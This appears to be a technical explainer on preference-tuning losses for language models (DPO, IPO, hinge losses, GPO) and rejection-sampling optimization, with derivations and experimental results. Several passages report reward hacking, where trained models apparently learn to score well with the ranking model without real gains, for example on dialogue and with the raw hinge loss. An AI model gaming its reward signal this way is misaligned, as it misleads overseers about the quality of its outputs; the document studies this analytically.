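The hinge loss captures which response most people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it, so a 60% majority and a 95% majority lead to the same gap. The logistic loss recovers the log odds, which under the Bradley–Terry model are the difference in rewards. With $\gamma = \beta$ it therefore recovers the target policy, unlike the hinge loss. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes IPO as setting one uniform target for every pair. This is true of a single label, but when labels for the same pair conflict, the opposite targets are averaged, and the resulting gap still reflects the strength of the preference.

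With more than two responses, the hinge loss may not determine their order. In the toy case, A, B and C have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. If people compare each pair equally often, then under Bradley–Terry 62% prefer B to A, 62% prefer C to B and 73% prefer C to A. The logistic loss recovers the gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The hinge loss is smallest when C scores 1 above A and B scores anywhere from A's score to C's, including a tie with either.

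All of this assumes that many people judge each pair, which is rare in real datasets. Most pairs in OpenAI's summarization data have a single label, so the observed preference is 100% one way and the logistic loss has no finite minimum. Azar and colleagues point out that a true preference of 80% can easily look unanimous in a small sample, and that DPO would then drive the rejected response's probability to zero however strong the KL penalty. A separately trained reward model usually underfits these labels, which keeps the rewards finite and accidentally protects the policy, but DPO loses that protection because it has no separate reward model.

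Labels from a ranking model have the same problem. If the model always picks the response with the higher predicted probability of being preferred, the label is the same whether that probability is 55% or 95%. In practice, the logistic loss can learn the strength of a preference only by generalizing across similar pairs, so the hinge loss's disadvantage is probably smaller than the table suggests.

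### Generalized Preference Optimization

In February 2024, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind generalized these losses in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO). They observed that any reasonable loss for binary classification can be turned into a preference loss by replacing the classifier's score with $\beta\rho$. The general form is the average of $f(\beta\rho)$ over the preference pairs, where $f$ is convex and slopes downward at zero. $\beta$ plays the role of the slope $\gamma$, so a larger $\beta$ means a smaller margin and stronger regularization.

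| Loss | $f(z)$ | Existing method | Effect on a pair with a large lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | DPO | lead keeps growing, ever more slowly |
| Exponential | $e^{-z}$ | none | lead keeps growing, ever more slowly |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{z})^2$ | none | lead keeps growing, ever more slowly |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-z)$ | SLiC (normalized) | none |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0, 1-z)^2$ | none | none |
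| Squared | $(z-1)^2$ | IPO | lead shrinks |

The Savage loss doesn't quite belong in the family because it isn't convex. It levels off at 1 for pairs that the model gets badly wrong, which a convex function can't do.

The paper's main theorem extends DPO's derivation to all of these losses. Minimizing the GPO loss with some $f$ gives the same policy as fitting a reward function to the preference pairs with that $f$ and then maximizing the reward minus the KL penalty. The proof is a change of variables, because every reward function corresponds to a policy through $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$ plus a constant.

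The normalized hinge finds the best policy for a reward function fitted with the hinge loss, but that reward reflects only the majority's choice. This is consistent with the earlier conclusion that the hinge loss misses the target policy, because the two statements are about different rewards. The theorem doesn't cover the raw hinge, which leaves out the SFT model.

#### Why the tail of the loss matters

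The theorem describes the exact minimum, which real training doesn't reach, so Tang and colleagues also asked how these losses keep the policy near the SFT model along the way. Near the start of training, when $\rho$ is small, a smooth loss is approximately

$$f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$$

The middle term favors the preferred responses, and the last one pulls every lead back toward zero. The ratio $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$, which measures the strength of this pull, is 1 for the squared loss and 0.5 for the logistic loss, so early in training DPO behaves like IPO with half the $\beta$. The hinge is a straight line near zero, so it has no pull there, and its regularization comes entirely from its gradient becoming zero once the lead reaches the margin.

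Further from the start, the shape of the tail takes over. Tang and colleagues illustrated this with an example from Azar and colleagues that has only three possible responses. The dataset holds one copy of each pair, with $y_1$ preferred to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$, and $y_1$ to $y_3$, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. With the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, the policy ended up always choosing $y_1$, even at $\beta = 1$. With the other three it stayed closer to the reference. One can work out by hand where training should stop at $\beta = 1$:

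| Loss | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | approaches 1 | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |
| Hinge | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Squared | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

So for the same $\beta$, the hinge and squared losses regularize more than the logistic loss. The example is extreme because its preferences are perfectly consistent. Tang and colleagues expect the logistic loss to behave reasonably well on real preferences, which are almost never unanimous.

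None of these losses directly limits the KL divergence. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence is the gradient of $\frac{1}{2}\rho^2$ averaged over pairs sampled from the current policy, whereas the offline losses average over pairs in the dataset. A model can therefore stay close to the SFT model on the dataset's responses and drift elsewhere. They trained T5 summarization models on OpenAI's preference data and measured both the KL divergence and the squared term. With strong regularization the two rose together, the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30 and the squared term from about 0.03 to 3. With weak regularization, this relationship no longer held. The logistic loss seemed slightly less stable than the others.

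#### Do the variants perform differently?

Tang and colleagues then ran two experiments on summarization. In the first, they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on OpenAI's data and treated its judgments as ground truth. They used it both to relabel the training pairs and to judge the results, so the labels and the evaluation were fully consistent. They trained smaller T5 models with each of the six losses at a range of $\beta$ values for 20,000 steps, and every 2,000 steps they compared each model's summaries with those of a strong fixed opponent.

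For all six losses, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the SFT model and then fell. This is over-optimization again, but without a separate reward model. The peak win rate was about the same for every loss and came at a similar KL divergence, but the $\beta$ needed to reach it was around 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and around 10 for the rest.

These results only partly confirm the theory about tails. In theory, the hinge loss should regularize strongly, like the squared loss, but its best $\beta$ was close to that of the logistic loss, and at large $\beta$ its KL divergence was between those of the other two. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the losses. The prompts also came from the training set.

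The second experiment used the original human labels, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge and 2,000 test summaries. All the losses did best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, and their peak results were again similar. In head-to-head comparisons at $\beta = 0.1$, where the hinge margin is 10, they were mostly on par. For most losses, the best $\beta$ was about ten times smaller than in the first experiment, even though the task was the same, so a value tuned on one set of labels may not work well with another.

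The evidence supports the paper's conclusion that choosing a good $\beta$ matters more than choosing $f$, at least for summarization with T5 models. It also agrees with the RSO paper, where human raters had no clear preference between the normalized hinge and logistic losses. Tang and colleagues did not test the raw hinge with cross-entropy, so the evidence does not extend to it. They also used the same fixed pairs for all six losses, so the experiments can't show whether better pairs would have helped more than a better loss.

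## Rejection-sampling optimization in September 2023: drawing pairs from the estimated target policy

In the RSO paper, Liu and colleagues varied the training pairs as well as the loss. They drew a large batch of samples from the SFT model, used a ranking model to select a smaller set that resembles samples from the target policy, and trained on pairs from that set.

### The complaint about DPO and SLiC

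A preference loss fits a formula for how likely people are to prefer one response to another, and the unknown in that formula is the target policy $\pi^*$. Liu and colleagues treat this as density estimation, which means estimating a probability distribution from data, and conclude that the best data would be labelled pairs drawn from $\pi^*$ itself.

By that standard, both earlier methods train on pairs from the wrong distribution. DPO uses responses written by other models, and the sample-and-rank variant of SLiC-HF uses responses from the SFT model, which is only the starting point. Rafailov and colleagues had suggested sampling pairs from the SFT model and having people label them. Liu and colleagues object that this is still not strictly maximum likelihood estimation, because the samples don't come from $\pi^*$.

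Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ before training, since finding it is the goal of training. Liu and colleagues therefore use an estimate, $\pi_r$, which is the SFT distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, with rewards $r$ from a ranking model.

### From 64 samples to four pairs

For each prompt in the SFT training set, RSO works as follows:

1. Sample 64 responses from the SFT model.
2. Choose one at random as a baseline, and have the ranking model compare each of the others with it.
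3. Turn each comparison into a reward.
4. Keep 8 of the 64 by rejection sampling.
5. Group the 8 into four pairs and have the ranking model label the better response in each.
6. Train the SFT model on the labelled pairs with the raw hinge, normalized hinge or logistic loss.

The ranking model is the same kind and size as in SLiC-HF. It is slightly less accurate on a second dataset, of conversations with an AI assistant, where it agrees with the human label on 69.75% of held-out comparisons.

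Rejection sampling needs a score for each response, which a ranking model doesn't supply directly. Liu and colleagues get one from the Bradley–Terry formula by fixing the baseline's reward at zero. The probability that a response $y$ beats the baseline $y_b$ is then $\sigma(r)$, so the reward is the inverse of that function:

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \text{the ranking model's probability that } y \text{ beats } y_b$$

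A response with an 88% chance of beating the baseline has a reward of 2. Chances of 82%, 73% and 50% give rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0.

If the ranking model followed the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, the choice of baseline wouldn't matter, because a different baseline would shift every reward by the same amount. A real ranking model may make inconsistent predictions, and a poor baseline makes this worse. When nearly every candidate beats the baseline, the probabilities are close to 1, where the formula magnifies small differences. For example, probabilities of 99% and 99.5% correspond to rewards of 4.6 and 5.3. Liu and colleagues mention fitting the rewards to comparisons between all the candidates instead, but leave this for future work.

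RSO draws 64 samples and makes 67 ranking-model calls per prompt (63 for the rewards and 4 for the labels), compared with 8 samples and 7 calls in SLiC-HF. For the 117,000 TL;DR training posts, this comes to about 7.5 million samples and 7.8 million calls. Liu and colleagues report that sampling and ranking take less than 10% of the total training time, because each ranking call outputs a single token and the work can run in parallel across the dataset. When many machines work at once, the share of time can understate the share of compute.

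### Deriving the acceptance rule

Rejection sampling draws from a distribution that is hard to sample, here $\pi_r$, by using one that is easy to sample, here the SFT model. It finds the smallest constant $M$ for which $M\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is at least $\pi_r$ for every response. It then draws a response from the SFT model and accepts it with probability $\pi_r / (M\pi_{\text{SFT}})$.

Neither $\pi_r$ nor $M$ is easy to compute, because both involve the normalizing constant $Z(x)$. The ratio is much simpler. Dividing the formula for $\pi_r$ by the SFT probability gives

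$$\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

$M$ is the largest value this ratio takes, which occurs at the highest reward, $r_{\max}$:

$$M = \frac{\exp(r_{\max}/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

Dividing the first expression by the second cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves the acceptance probability:

$$\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} = \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

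So the algorithm needs only the rewards. The SFT probability drops out of the rule because the SFT model already proposes its likelier responses more often.

In the toy case from the background section, this recovers the right distribution. At $\beta = 0.5$, the rule accepts A, B and C (with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1) with probabilities of 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Multiplying these by the SFT probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 gives 0.081, 0.110 and 0.100. Dividing by their total of 0.29 gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, matching the target probabilities in the earlier table. The total is also the share of proposals that the algorithm accepts.

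Theorem 1 of the RSO paper states that, as the number of candidates goes to infinity, the algorithm produces distinct samples from $\pi_r$, and its expected acceptance rate is the average of $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$ over the SFT model's responses.

### Best-of-N as a limiting case

Suppose four candidates have rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. Their acceptance probabilities depend heavily on $\beta$:

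| Reward | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | under 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1 | under 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 0 | under 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the algorithm accepts only the highest-reward candidate, which is best-of-N selection. To keep $k$ responses, it repeatedly selects the best remaining candidate, which yields the top $k$ of $N$. As $\beta$ approaches infinity, it accepts every candidate, and RSO reduces to training on pairs sampled from the SFT policy.

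In work on language models, "rejection sampling" usually means filtering a model's responses with a reward model and fine-tuning on the top ones, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 Chat, among others, used it in that sense. Liu and colleagues use the term in its statistical sense, and they show that the selection step in the usual method is their algorithm at $\beta = 0$. They argue that this setting relies too heavily on the reward model because nothing keeps the samples near the SFT model. They recommend a small $\beta$ if the reward model is accurate and robust and a larger one otherwise.

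Even at $\beta = 0$, RSO differs from the usual method because it compares the selected responses with one another and trains on the results.

### The algorithm as code

The paper's appendix gives the algorithm as a short Python function that makes repeated passes through the candidates. At the start of each pass, it finds the highest remaining reward, $r_{\max}$. For each candidate with reward $r$, it draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and accepts the candidate if $u < \exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$. It removes the accepted candidates from the pool at the end of the pass, and it stops once it has enough.

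The correct rule is therefore to accept when $u$ is below the threshold. In the code from Liu and colleagues, this depends on the `continue` line after the test for $u$. Anyone copying the function should check for this line, because without it the code accepts exactly the candidates it should skip. The highest-reward candidate would then never be accepted, since its threshold is 1 and $u$ is always lower. This would contradict the paper's explanation of the algorithm, which guarantees that the best remaining candidate is accepted in each round.

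With the four candidates above, $\beta = 0.5$ and two responses to keep, a run might look like this:

| Reward | Pass 1 threshold | $u$ | Result | Pass 2 threshold | $u$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | accept | – | – | – |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.71 | skip | 1 | 0.83 | accept |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.40 | skip | – | – | – |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.55 | skip | – | – | – |

In the second pass, the candidate with a reward of 1.5 is the best one left, so its threshold rises from 0.37 to 1.

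### Where practice departs from the theorem

The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of candidates, but RSO has 64 and has to keep 8. Standard rejection sampling would keep drawing candidates until it had accepted enough. The RSO code instead returns to the candidates it rejected and applies a lower standard. Suppose one candidate has a reward of 6 and the other 63 have rewards below 2. At $\beta = 0.5$, the rule would accept each of the others with a probability below 0.0004, but the code still has to choose seven of them.

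The pool size also limits how far the kept responses can differ from the SFT model's usual output. Keeping 8 of 64 samples makes any type of response at most 8 times as common as it was in the pool, so the KL divergence of the kept responses from the pool is at most $\log 8$, or about 2.1. This limit applies only to the training pairs, and the loss can move the trained model further from the SFT model.

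Liu and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.7 from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. The SFT probability cancels in the derivation only if the proposals come from the SFT model's own distribution. With these settings, the accepted responses follow a target policy built on a sharpened version of the SFT model, which excludes any response containing a token outside the top 40.

The function samples without replacement, so it never keeps the same response twice. This makes sense for building pairs, because comparing a response with itself is useless. If the four candidates in the example were equally common, two independent draws from the target policy at $\beta = 0.5$ would pick the same response about half the time. But sampling without replacement also weakens the selection, and if the function kept all 64 candidates, $\beta$ would have no effect on which responses were kept.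 The code also stores the candidates in a Python dictionary, which merges identical responses, so a response that the SFT model writes five times counts as one candidate. This probably matters little for long responses, which rarely repeat exactly.

### Does maximum likelihood require samples from the target policy?

Liu and colleagues' main theoretical argument is that maximum likelihood estimation of $\pi^*$ needs pairs sampled from $\pi^*$. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, repeats their maximum-likelihood interpretation. Their argument seems wrong as stated, although a weaker version holds.

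Suppose the pairs come from some distribution $\mu$. The probability of observing a pair and its label is the probability that $\mu$ produces the pair, times the probability of the label given the pair. In logarithms, with $\rho$ for the normalized lead, the total over the dataset is

$$\sum \log \mu(y^+, y^- \mid x) \;+\; \sum \log \sigma(\beta\rho)$$

The first sum does not involve the weights of the model being trained, so it has no effect on which weights are best. The second sum is the DPO loss with its sign reversed. Minimizing that loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation for any $\mu$, including a dataset of other models' responses. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists as an advantage of DPO that its loss does not depend on how the samples were produced. Liu and colleagues themselves remark that the preference formula does not depend on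 the distribution of the pairs.

Density estimation is also a misleading description of the task, because density estimation learns from how often each response occurs. If the pairs really came from $\pi^*$, their frequencies would be evidence about $\pi^*$, and a full maximum likelihood method would also reward the model for making both responses probable. RSO's losses have no term that does this. The maximum-likelihood argument applies to only one of the three losses, since neither version of the hinge loss is a likelihood.

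Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved a precise version of the result in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. For a finite set of responses, DPO's exact solution is the same under every sampling distribution that gives each response some probability if and only if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If they do, the true rewards predict the preferences on every pair correctly, so they remain the solution however often each pair is sampled. Conversely, suppose the solution is the same for every such distribution. When nearly all the samples involve one particular pair, the solution has to match people's preferences on that pair. This is true of every pair, so the Bradley–Terry formula must fit them all.

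Even if maximum likelihood did require samples from the policy being estimated, RSO's default settings would not provide them. With Bradley–Terry preferences, the logistic loss at its default slope of 0.05 trains toward the target policy for a KL strength of 0.05, but RSO samples with a strength of 0.5. In the toy case, the policy for 0.05 gives response C more than 99.9% of the probability, while the policy RSO samples from gives it 34%.

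### Where the choice of pairs does matter

The choice of pairs still affects how much a model can learn from a limited dataset. In the Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative when the two responses are equally likely to win. A label on two equally good responses carries about 14 times as much information about the gap between them as a label on two responses whose rewards differ by 4, where the better one wins 98% of the time. Samples from the target policy contain fewer bad responses, so more of the labels help separate good responses from slightly better ones.

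*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) addresses a general version of this problem, in which a model trains on one distribution and then has to predict on another. If the model has the right form, ordinary maximum likelihood on the training data is the best method available, up to a constant factor. The error shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(I_T\, I_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

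where $n$ is the number of examples and $I_S$ and $I_T$ measure how much information an example from the training distribution and from the target distribution carries about each parameter. If the training examples carry a quarter as much information as the target examples about every parameter, one needs four times as many for the same accuracy. This is the best case for RSO when Bradley–Terry holds, and it concerns the amount of data required, which is a weaker claim than the one Liu and colleagues make.

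The target policy isn't necessarily the best place to sample pairs from. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) explains that the most informative set of comparisons depends on the unknown rewards, so no single choice is best in every case. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) argues for pairs with a large gap in both reward and current probability, because training on them gives a better bound on how fast DPO converges. This criterion concerns the speed of optimization rather than the information in the labels, and the two can favor opposite pairs.

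#### When Bradley–Terry is wrong

The case for RSO is stronger if the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit people's preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example in which three people each have a consistent ranking of three responses:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | F | D | E |
| Person 2 | E | F | D |
| Person 3 | D | E | F |

Two of the three people prefer D to E, two prefer E to F, and two prefer F to D. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) includes a short proof that no rewards can reproduce such a cycle. The three reward differences would have to be equal, but they also add up to zero, so each would be zero and every comparison would be a tie.

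The best-fitting rewards then depend on which responses the dataset contains. Using the condition for DPO's exact solution that Chen and colleagues derive, one can calculate them for three sampling distributions:

| Share of samples (D, E, F) | Reward of D | Reward of E | Reward of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |

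The top response changes from D to E although nobody's preferences have changed, and more data would not fix this. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* also proves that the fitted rewards correctly predict how often each response would beat a random response from the sampling distribution. If that distribution is the target policy, the rewards correctly predict how often each response would beat the kind of text the trained model should produce. This is probably the best theoretical argument for RSO.

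It may also apply to RSO more than to most methods. If the ranking model always labels its predicted winner as better, all the labels for a pair agree, and no finite rewards can match them. The condition under which sampling doesn't matter therefore fails.

However, Chen and colleagues show for IPO that, under certain conditions on the preferences, shifting the samples toward better responses widens the gaps in the learned policy and reduces its diversity. For DPO they prove a weaker result, that small shifts toward more uniform sampling narrow the gaps on average.

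#### Responses the SFT model rarely writes

All of these results assume that the samples cover the responses that matter. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) constructs a case with two responses in which the reference model almost never produces the better one. DPO fails in this case even if it collects new pairs during training, because the better response may never appear in the data, and without it the policy stays where it started.

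RSO has the same limitation, because rejection sampling can only keep responses that the SFT model generates. If the SFT model writes a certain kind of response once in a thousand attempts, the chance of getting at least one is about 6% with 64 samples and 0.8% with 8. RSO therefore covers more kinds of response than SLiC-HF, mostly because it draws more samples.

### Errors in the ranking model

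RSO samples from $\pi_r$, an estimate whose accuracy depends on the ranking model. An error of $e$ in a candidate's reward multiplies its weight in $\pi_r$ by $\exp(e/\beta)$. If the ranking model gives a response an 82% chance of beating the baseline when the true figure is 73%, the reward is too high by about 0.5. This multiplies the response's weight by about 2.7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.05$.

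The same model then labels the pairs, so labeling can't correct a bias introduced during sampling. If the model overrates long summaries, rejection sampling selects longer candidates, and the labels favor the longest of those. Liu and colleagues also use this model to choose which checkpoint to keep. In DPO, by contrast, people label the pairs, though the responses may come from other models.

Liu and colleagues justify relying on a ranking model by arguing that judging which of two responses is better is easier to learn than writing a good one. Once trained, the ranking model can label as many new responses as needed, including responses much closer to the trained model's own output than those in the human dataset. The argument is plausible, and it would also explain the gains from SFT-sampled pairs in SLiC-HF, where the human comparisons were the same and only the sampled responses and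 their labels were new.

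## What the RSO experiments showed

Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model in nine ways, combining each of three losses (raw hinge, normalized hinge and logistic) with each of three sources of pairs (direct, SFT-sampled and target-sampled). The logistic loss on direct pairs is DPO. An 11-billion-parameter T5 ranking model labelled the sampled pairs.

The experiments used two tasks: TL;DR summarization and a set of helpfulness dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had compared two replies from an AI assistant. The dialogues have no separately written references, so the SFT model trained on the replies people preferred.

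### Four judges

The experiments used three automatic judges to measure win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge picks the trained model's response over the reference. One judge was the ranking model that had labelled the pairs. It was also used to select the checkpoint from each run, so its scores are the most likely to be inflated.

The RSO paper's "gold" reward model is a second model, Google's PaLM 2-S, trained on the same human-labeled data as the ranking model, so it is less independent than its name suggests. If the labels favor long responses, both models will probably learn to favor them too. The gold model agrees with held-out human labels 76.07% of the time on TL;DR and 70.18% on dialogue, about 3 points and half a point more often than the ranking model. The term "gold" comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which aimed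 to measure over-optimization without paying for human labels. It treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Unlike in the RSO paper, the gold model in that setup is correct by definition. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same approach, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplying the preferences.

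The third automatic judge, PaLM 2-L, is a general language model that was not trained on these preferences. It compares two responses after being given a few worked examples. Liu and colleagues queried it eight times per comparison, four times with the responses in swapped order, and averaged the verdicts. This is the best automatic measure in the paper, though the worked examples may introduce their own bias. The longer reply wins in all three dialogue examples, even though one of the winning replies lists risotto among sweet curries. The summarization examples are more balanced and sometimes favor concise summaries. The paper's result tables don't give response lengths, so readers can't check how much length affected the scores.

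The fourth judge was a group of human raters, who saw only some of the systems.

### The nine combinations

These are the win rates according to PaLM 2-L, in percent:

| Loss | TL;DR, direct | TL;DR, SFT-sampled | TL;DR, target-sampled | Dialogue, direct | Dialogue, SFT-sampled | Dialogue, target-sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 67.72 | 69.02 | 71.86 | 24.01 | 39.56 | 40.98 |
| Normalized hinge | 66.63 | 68.46 | 70.84 | 22.89 | 35.96 | 38.58 |
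| Raw hinge | 60.54 | 67.34 | 69.26 | 15.69 | 30.66 | 32.56 |

RSO differs from DPO in two ways. It trains on sampled pairs, as SLiC-HF had already done, and it selects the samples by rejection sampling, which is new.

On dialogue, with the logistic loss, switching to SFT-sampled pairs adds 15.6 points and rejection sampling adds another 1.4. More than nine tenths of RSO's advantage over DPO on this task therefore comes from using SFT-sampled pairs, an idea that predates RSO. On TL;DR, the same two changes add 1.3 and 2.8 points, so rejection sampling contributes about two thirds of a much smaller gain.

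Rejection sampling helped with every loss on both tasks, but the gains were small, between 1.4 and 2.8 points, and not far above the noise in the judge's scores. The paper reports the SFT-sampled logistic run on TL;DR in two tables. The ranking-model win rate is 88.63% in both, but PaLM 2-L's score is 69.02% in one and 68.51% in the other. PaLM 2-L probably judged the same model twice.

It isn't clear why direct pairs did so badly on dialogue. The ranking model may help by applying the same standard to every pair, which would smooth over noise in the human labels. In the paper's sample dialogue, a user asks for the fastest way to send a letter, and the DPO model repeats instructions to ask the post office for a tracking number. The RSO model's reply is coherent but recommends First Class mail, which is not the fastest option.

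On dialogue, the best RSO model's replies beat the reference 86.94% of the time according to the ranking model and 59.15% according to the gold model, but less than half the time according to PaLM 2-L. The ranking model is lenient in general, but the win rate it gave was 28 points higher than PaLM 2-L's for DPO and 46 points higher for RSO. On this task, RSO probably learned in part how to score well with the ranking model.

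### Would a plain tournament have done as well?

RSO draws 64 samples per prompt, while the SFT-sampled runs in the table draw 8. The extra samples alone might explain the gain, so Liu and colleagues tested this on TL;DR with the logistic loss. They compared labelling each candidate once, in pairs, with running a full knockout tournament as in SLiC-HF. The next table shows their results and the computation each method needs per prompt.

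| Method | Samples | Ranking calls | Training pairs | Ranking-model win rate | PaLM 2-L win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0 | existing data | 84.35 | 67.72 |
| 8 SFT samples, one round | 8 | 4 | 4 | 88.63 | 68.51 |
| 8 SFT samples, tournament | 8 | 7 | 7 | 90.69 | 68.57 |
| 64 SFT samples, one round | 64 | 32 | 32 | 88.91 | 68.84 |
| 64 SFT samples, tournament | 64 | 63 | 63 | 91.14 | 71.08 |
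| RSO, one round | 64 | 67 | 4 | 92.37 | 71.86 |
| RSO, tournament | 64 | 70 | 7 | 93.35 | 71.69 |

A tournament over all 64 samples came within 0.8 points of RSO with almost the same amount of sampling and ranking. That gap is barely larger than the half-point difference between the two scores for the same run. This suggests that most of the 2.8-point gain on TL;DR comes from selecting in some way from a large pool.

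The tournament also selects better responses. Of its 63 pairs, 32 come from the opening round and the other 31 are between candidates that have already won at least once. Nearly half the training pairs therefore compare good responses with each other, which is also the purpose of rejection sampling. Labelling 64 samples in a single round does not select responses this way, and it scored only 0.3 points above labelling 8. However, RSO reaches its result with 4 training pairs per prompt instead of 63, which is an advantage if each pass over the data has to be short.

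The table also suggests that an earlier result may have understated the benefit of more candidates. Zhao and colleagues found that going from 8 to 64 candidates barely helped SLiC-HF, but they measured this with the ranking model. By that measure the gain in the RSO paper is also tiny, from 90.69% to 91.14%, whereas it is 2.5 points when measured with PaLM 2-L.

Liu and colleagues argue that RSO's extra computation over SLiC-HF is justified because sampling happens once per prompt, while training may pass over the data several times. The model server can also process each prompt once and reuse the result for all 64 samples.

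### RAFT and ReST

The paper also includes two baselines that fine-tune on good samples and discard the rest. RAFT uses the best sample for each prompt as the new target, while ReST uses every sample with a normalized reward above 0.7. Both need 64 samples and 63 ranking calls per prompt, nearly the same as RSO.

| Method | TL;DR, ranking model | TL;DR, PaLM 2-L | Dialogue, ranking model | Dialogue, PaLM 2-L |
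|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, one round | 74.84 | 53.77 | 58.21 | 24.99 |
| ReST, one round | 49.03 | 34.36 | 43.48 | 15.58 |
| RSO, logistic | 92.37 | 71.86 | 86.94 | 40.98 |

RAFT trailed RSO by a large margin, which agrees with the SLiC-HF result that calibration works better than further fine-tuning on the best samples. One round of RAFT still did slightly better than DPO on dialogue, which again shows that the direct pairs were weak on that task.

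These are simplified versions of both methods, though. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) repeats the cycle of sampling, ranking and fine-tuning until the reward stops rising. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes several times on each batch of samples, with a threshold that rises from 0.7 to as high as 0.99, and then samples again from the improved model. On one of its translation benchmarks, the average reward was 70.9 for the supervised model, 77.8 after four rounds of fine-tuning, and 83.1 after a second batch of samples and three more rounds.

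Liu and colleagues ran each iterative method for one round to match their single round of RSO, which they note could also be repeated. The comparison is fair for a single round, but it gives little evidence of how the methods perform as their inventors use them. On TL;DR, the ReST model's ranking-model win rate was 49%, only slightly above the 45% that Zhao and colleagues had reported for an SFT model of the same size.

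### The raw hinge and over-optimization

On TL;DR, the raw hinge with target-sampled pairs has the highest ranking-model win rate of all nine runs (93.36%) but the lowest PaLM 2-L win rate of the three target-sampled runs (69.26%). Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, another name for over-optimization. The pattern is stronger in the direct runs, where the raw hinge beats DPO by 2.6 points on ranking-model win rate but trails it by 7.2 points on PaLM 2-L win rate.

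The diagnosis is plausible but depends on trusting PaLM 2-L. The raw hinge also scores highest under the gold reward model, at 84.40%, against 83.45% for the normalized hinge and 82.22% for the logistic loss. It therefore ranks first under both judges trained on human preferences, but not under PaLM 2-L, which was not trained on them. Length could explain the difference, because the raw hinge tends to lengthen summaries and reward models trained on this dataset are known to overrate long ones. Human raters could have settled the question, but the human evaluation did not include the raw hinge.

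On dialogue, the raw hinge loss is the worst of the three losses for every source of pairs, whether measured by PaLM 2-L or by the ranking model.

The RSO experiments don't test SLiC-HF as Zhao and colleagues ran it. The runs labeled "SLiC" used a margin of 20 instead of 1, with no cross-entropy term and no tournament. The raw hinge loss reached ranking-model win rates of 86.92% with direct pairs and 90.15% with SFT-sampled pairs. Each is about 4 points above the corresponding result with SLiC-HF's own settings, for the same size of policy and an equally accurate ranking model. A wider margin keeps each pair contributing to the loss for longer and so pushes the model harder toward the ranking model's preferences, which may partly explain the over-optimization.

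The normalized hinge and logistic losses performed similarly. PaLM 2-L scored the logistic loss higher in all six comparisons, usually by about 1 point and at most by 3.6. The logistic loss may be slightly better at this slope, but the choice of loss matters less than the source of the pairs.

### What human raters chose

Liu and colleagues ran their human study much as Zhao and colleagues had, with three Mechanical Turk raters per prompt and a majority vote on the best response. Each rater saw three responses to a prompt, from three models trained with the same loss but on pairs from different sources.

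| Task and loss | Direct | SFT-sampled | Target-sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, logistic | 21% (3.84) | 10% (3.74) | 48% (4.02) |
| TL;DR, normalized hinge | 21% (3.80) | 11% (3.68) | 46% (3.97) |
| Dialogue, logistic | 15% (3.04) | 22% (3.21) | 31% (3.37) |
| Dialogue, normalized hinge | 13% (3.33) | 22% (3.56) | 33% (3.60) |

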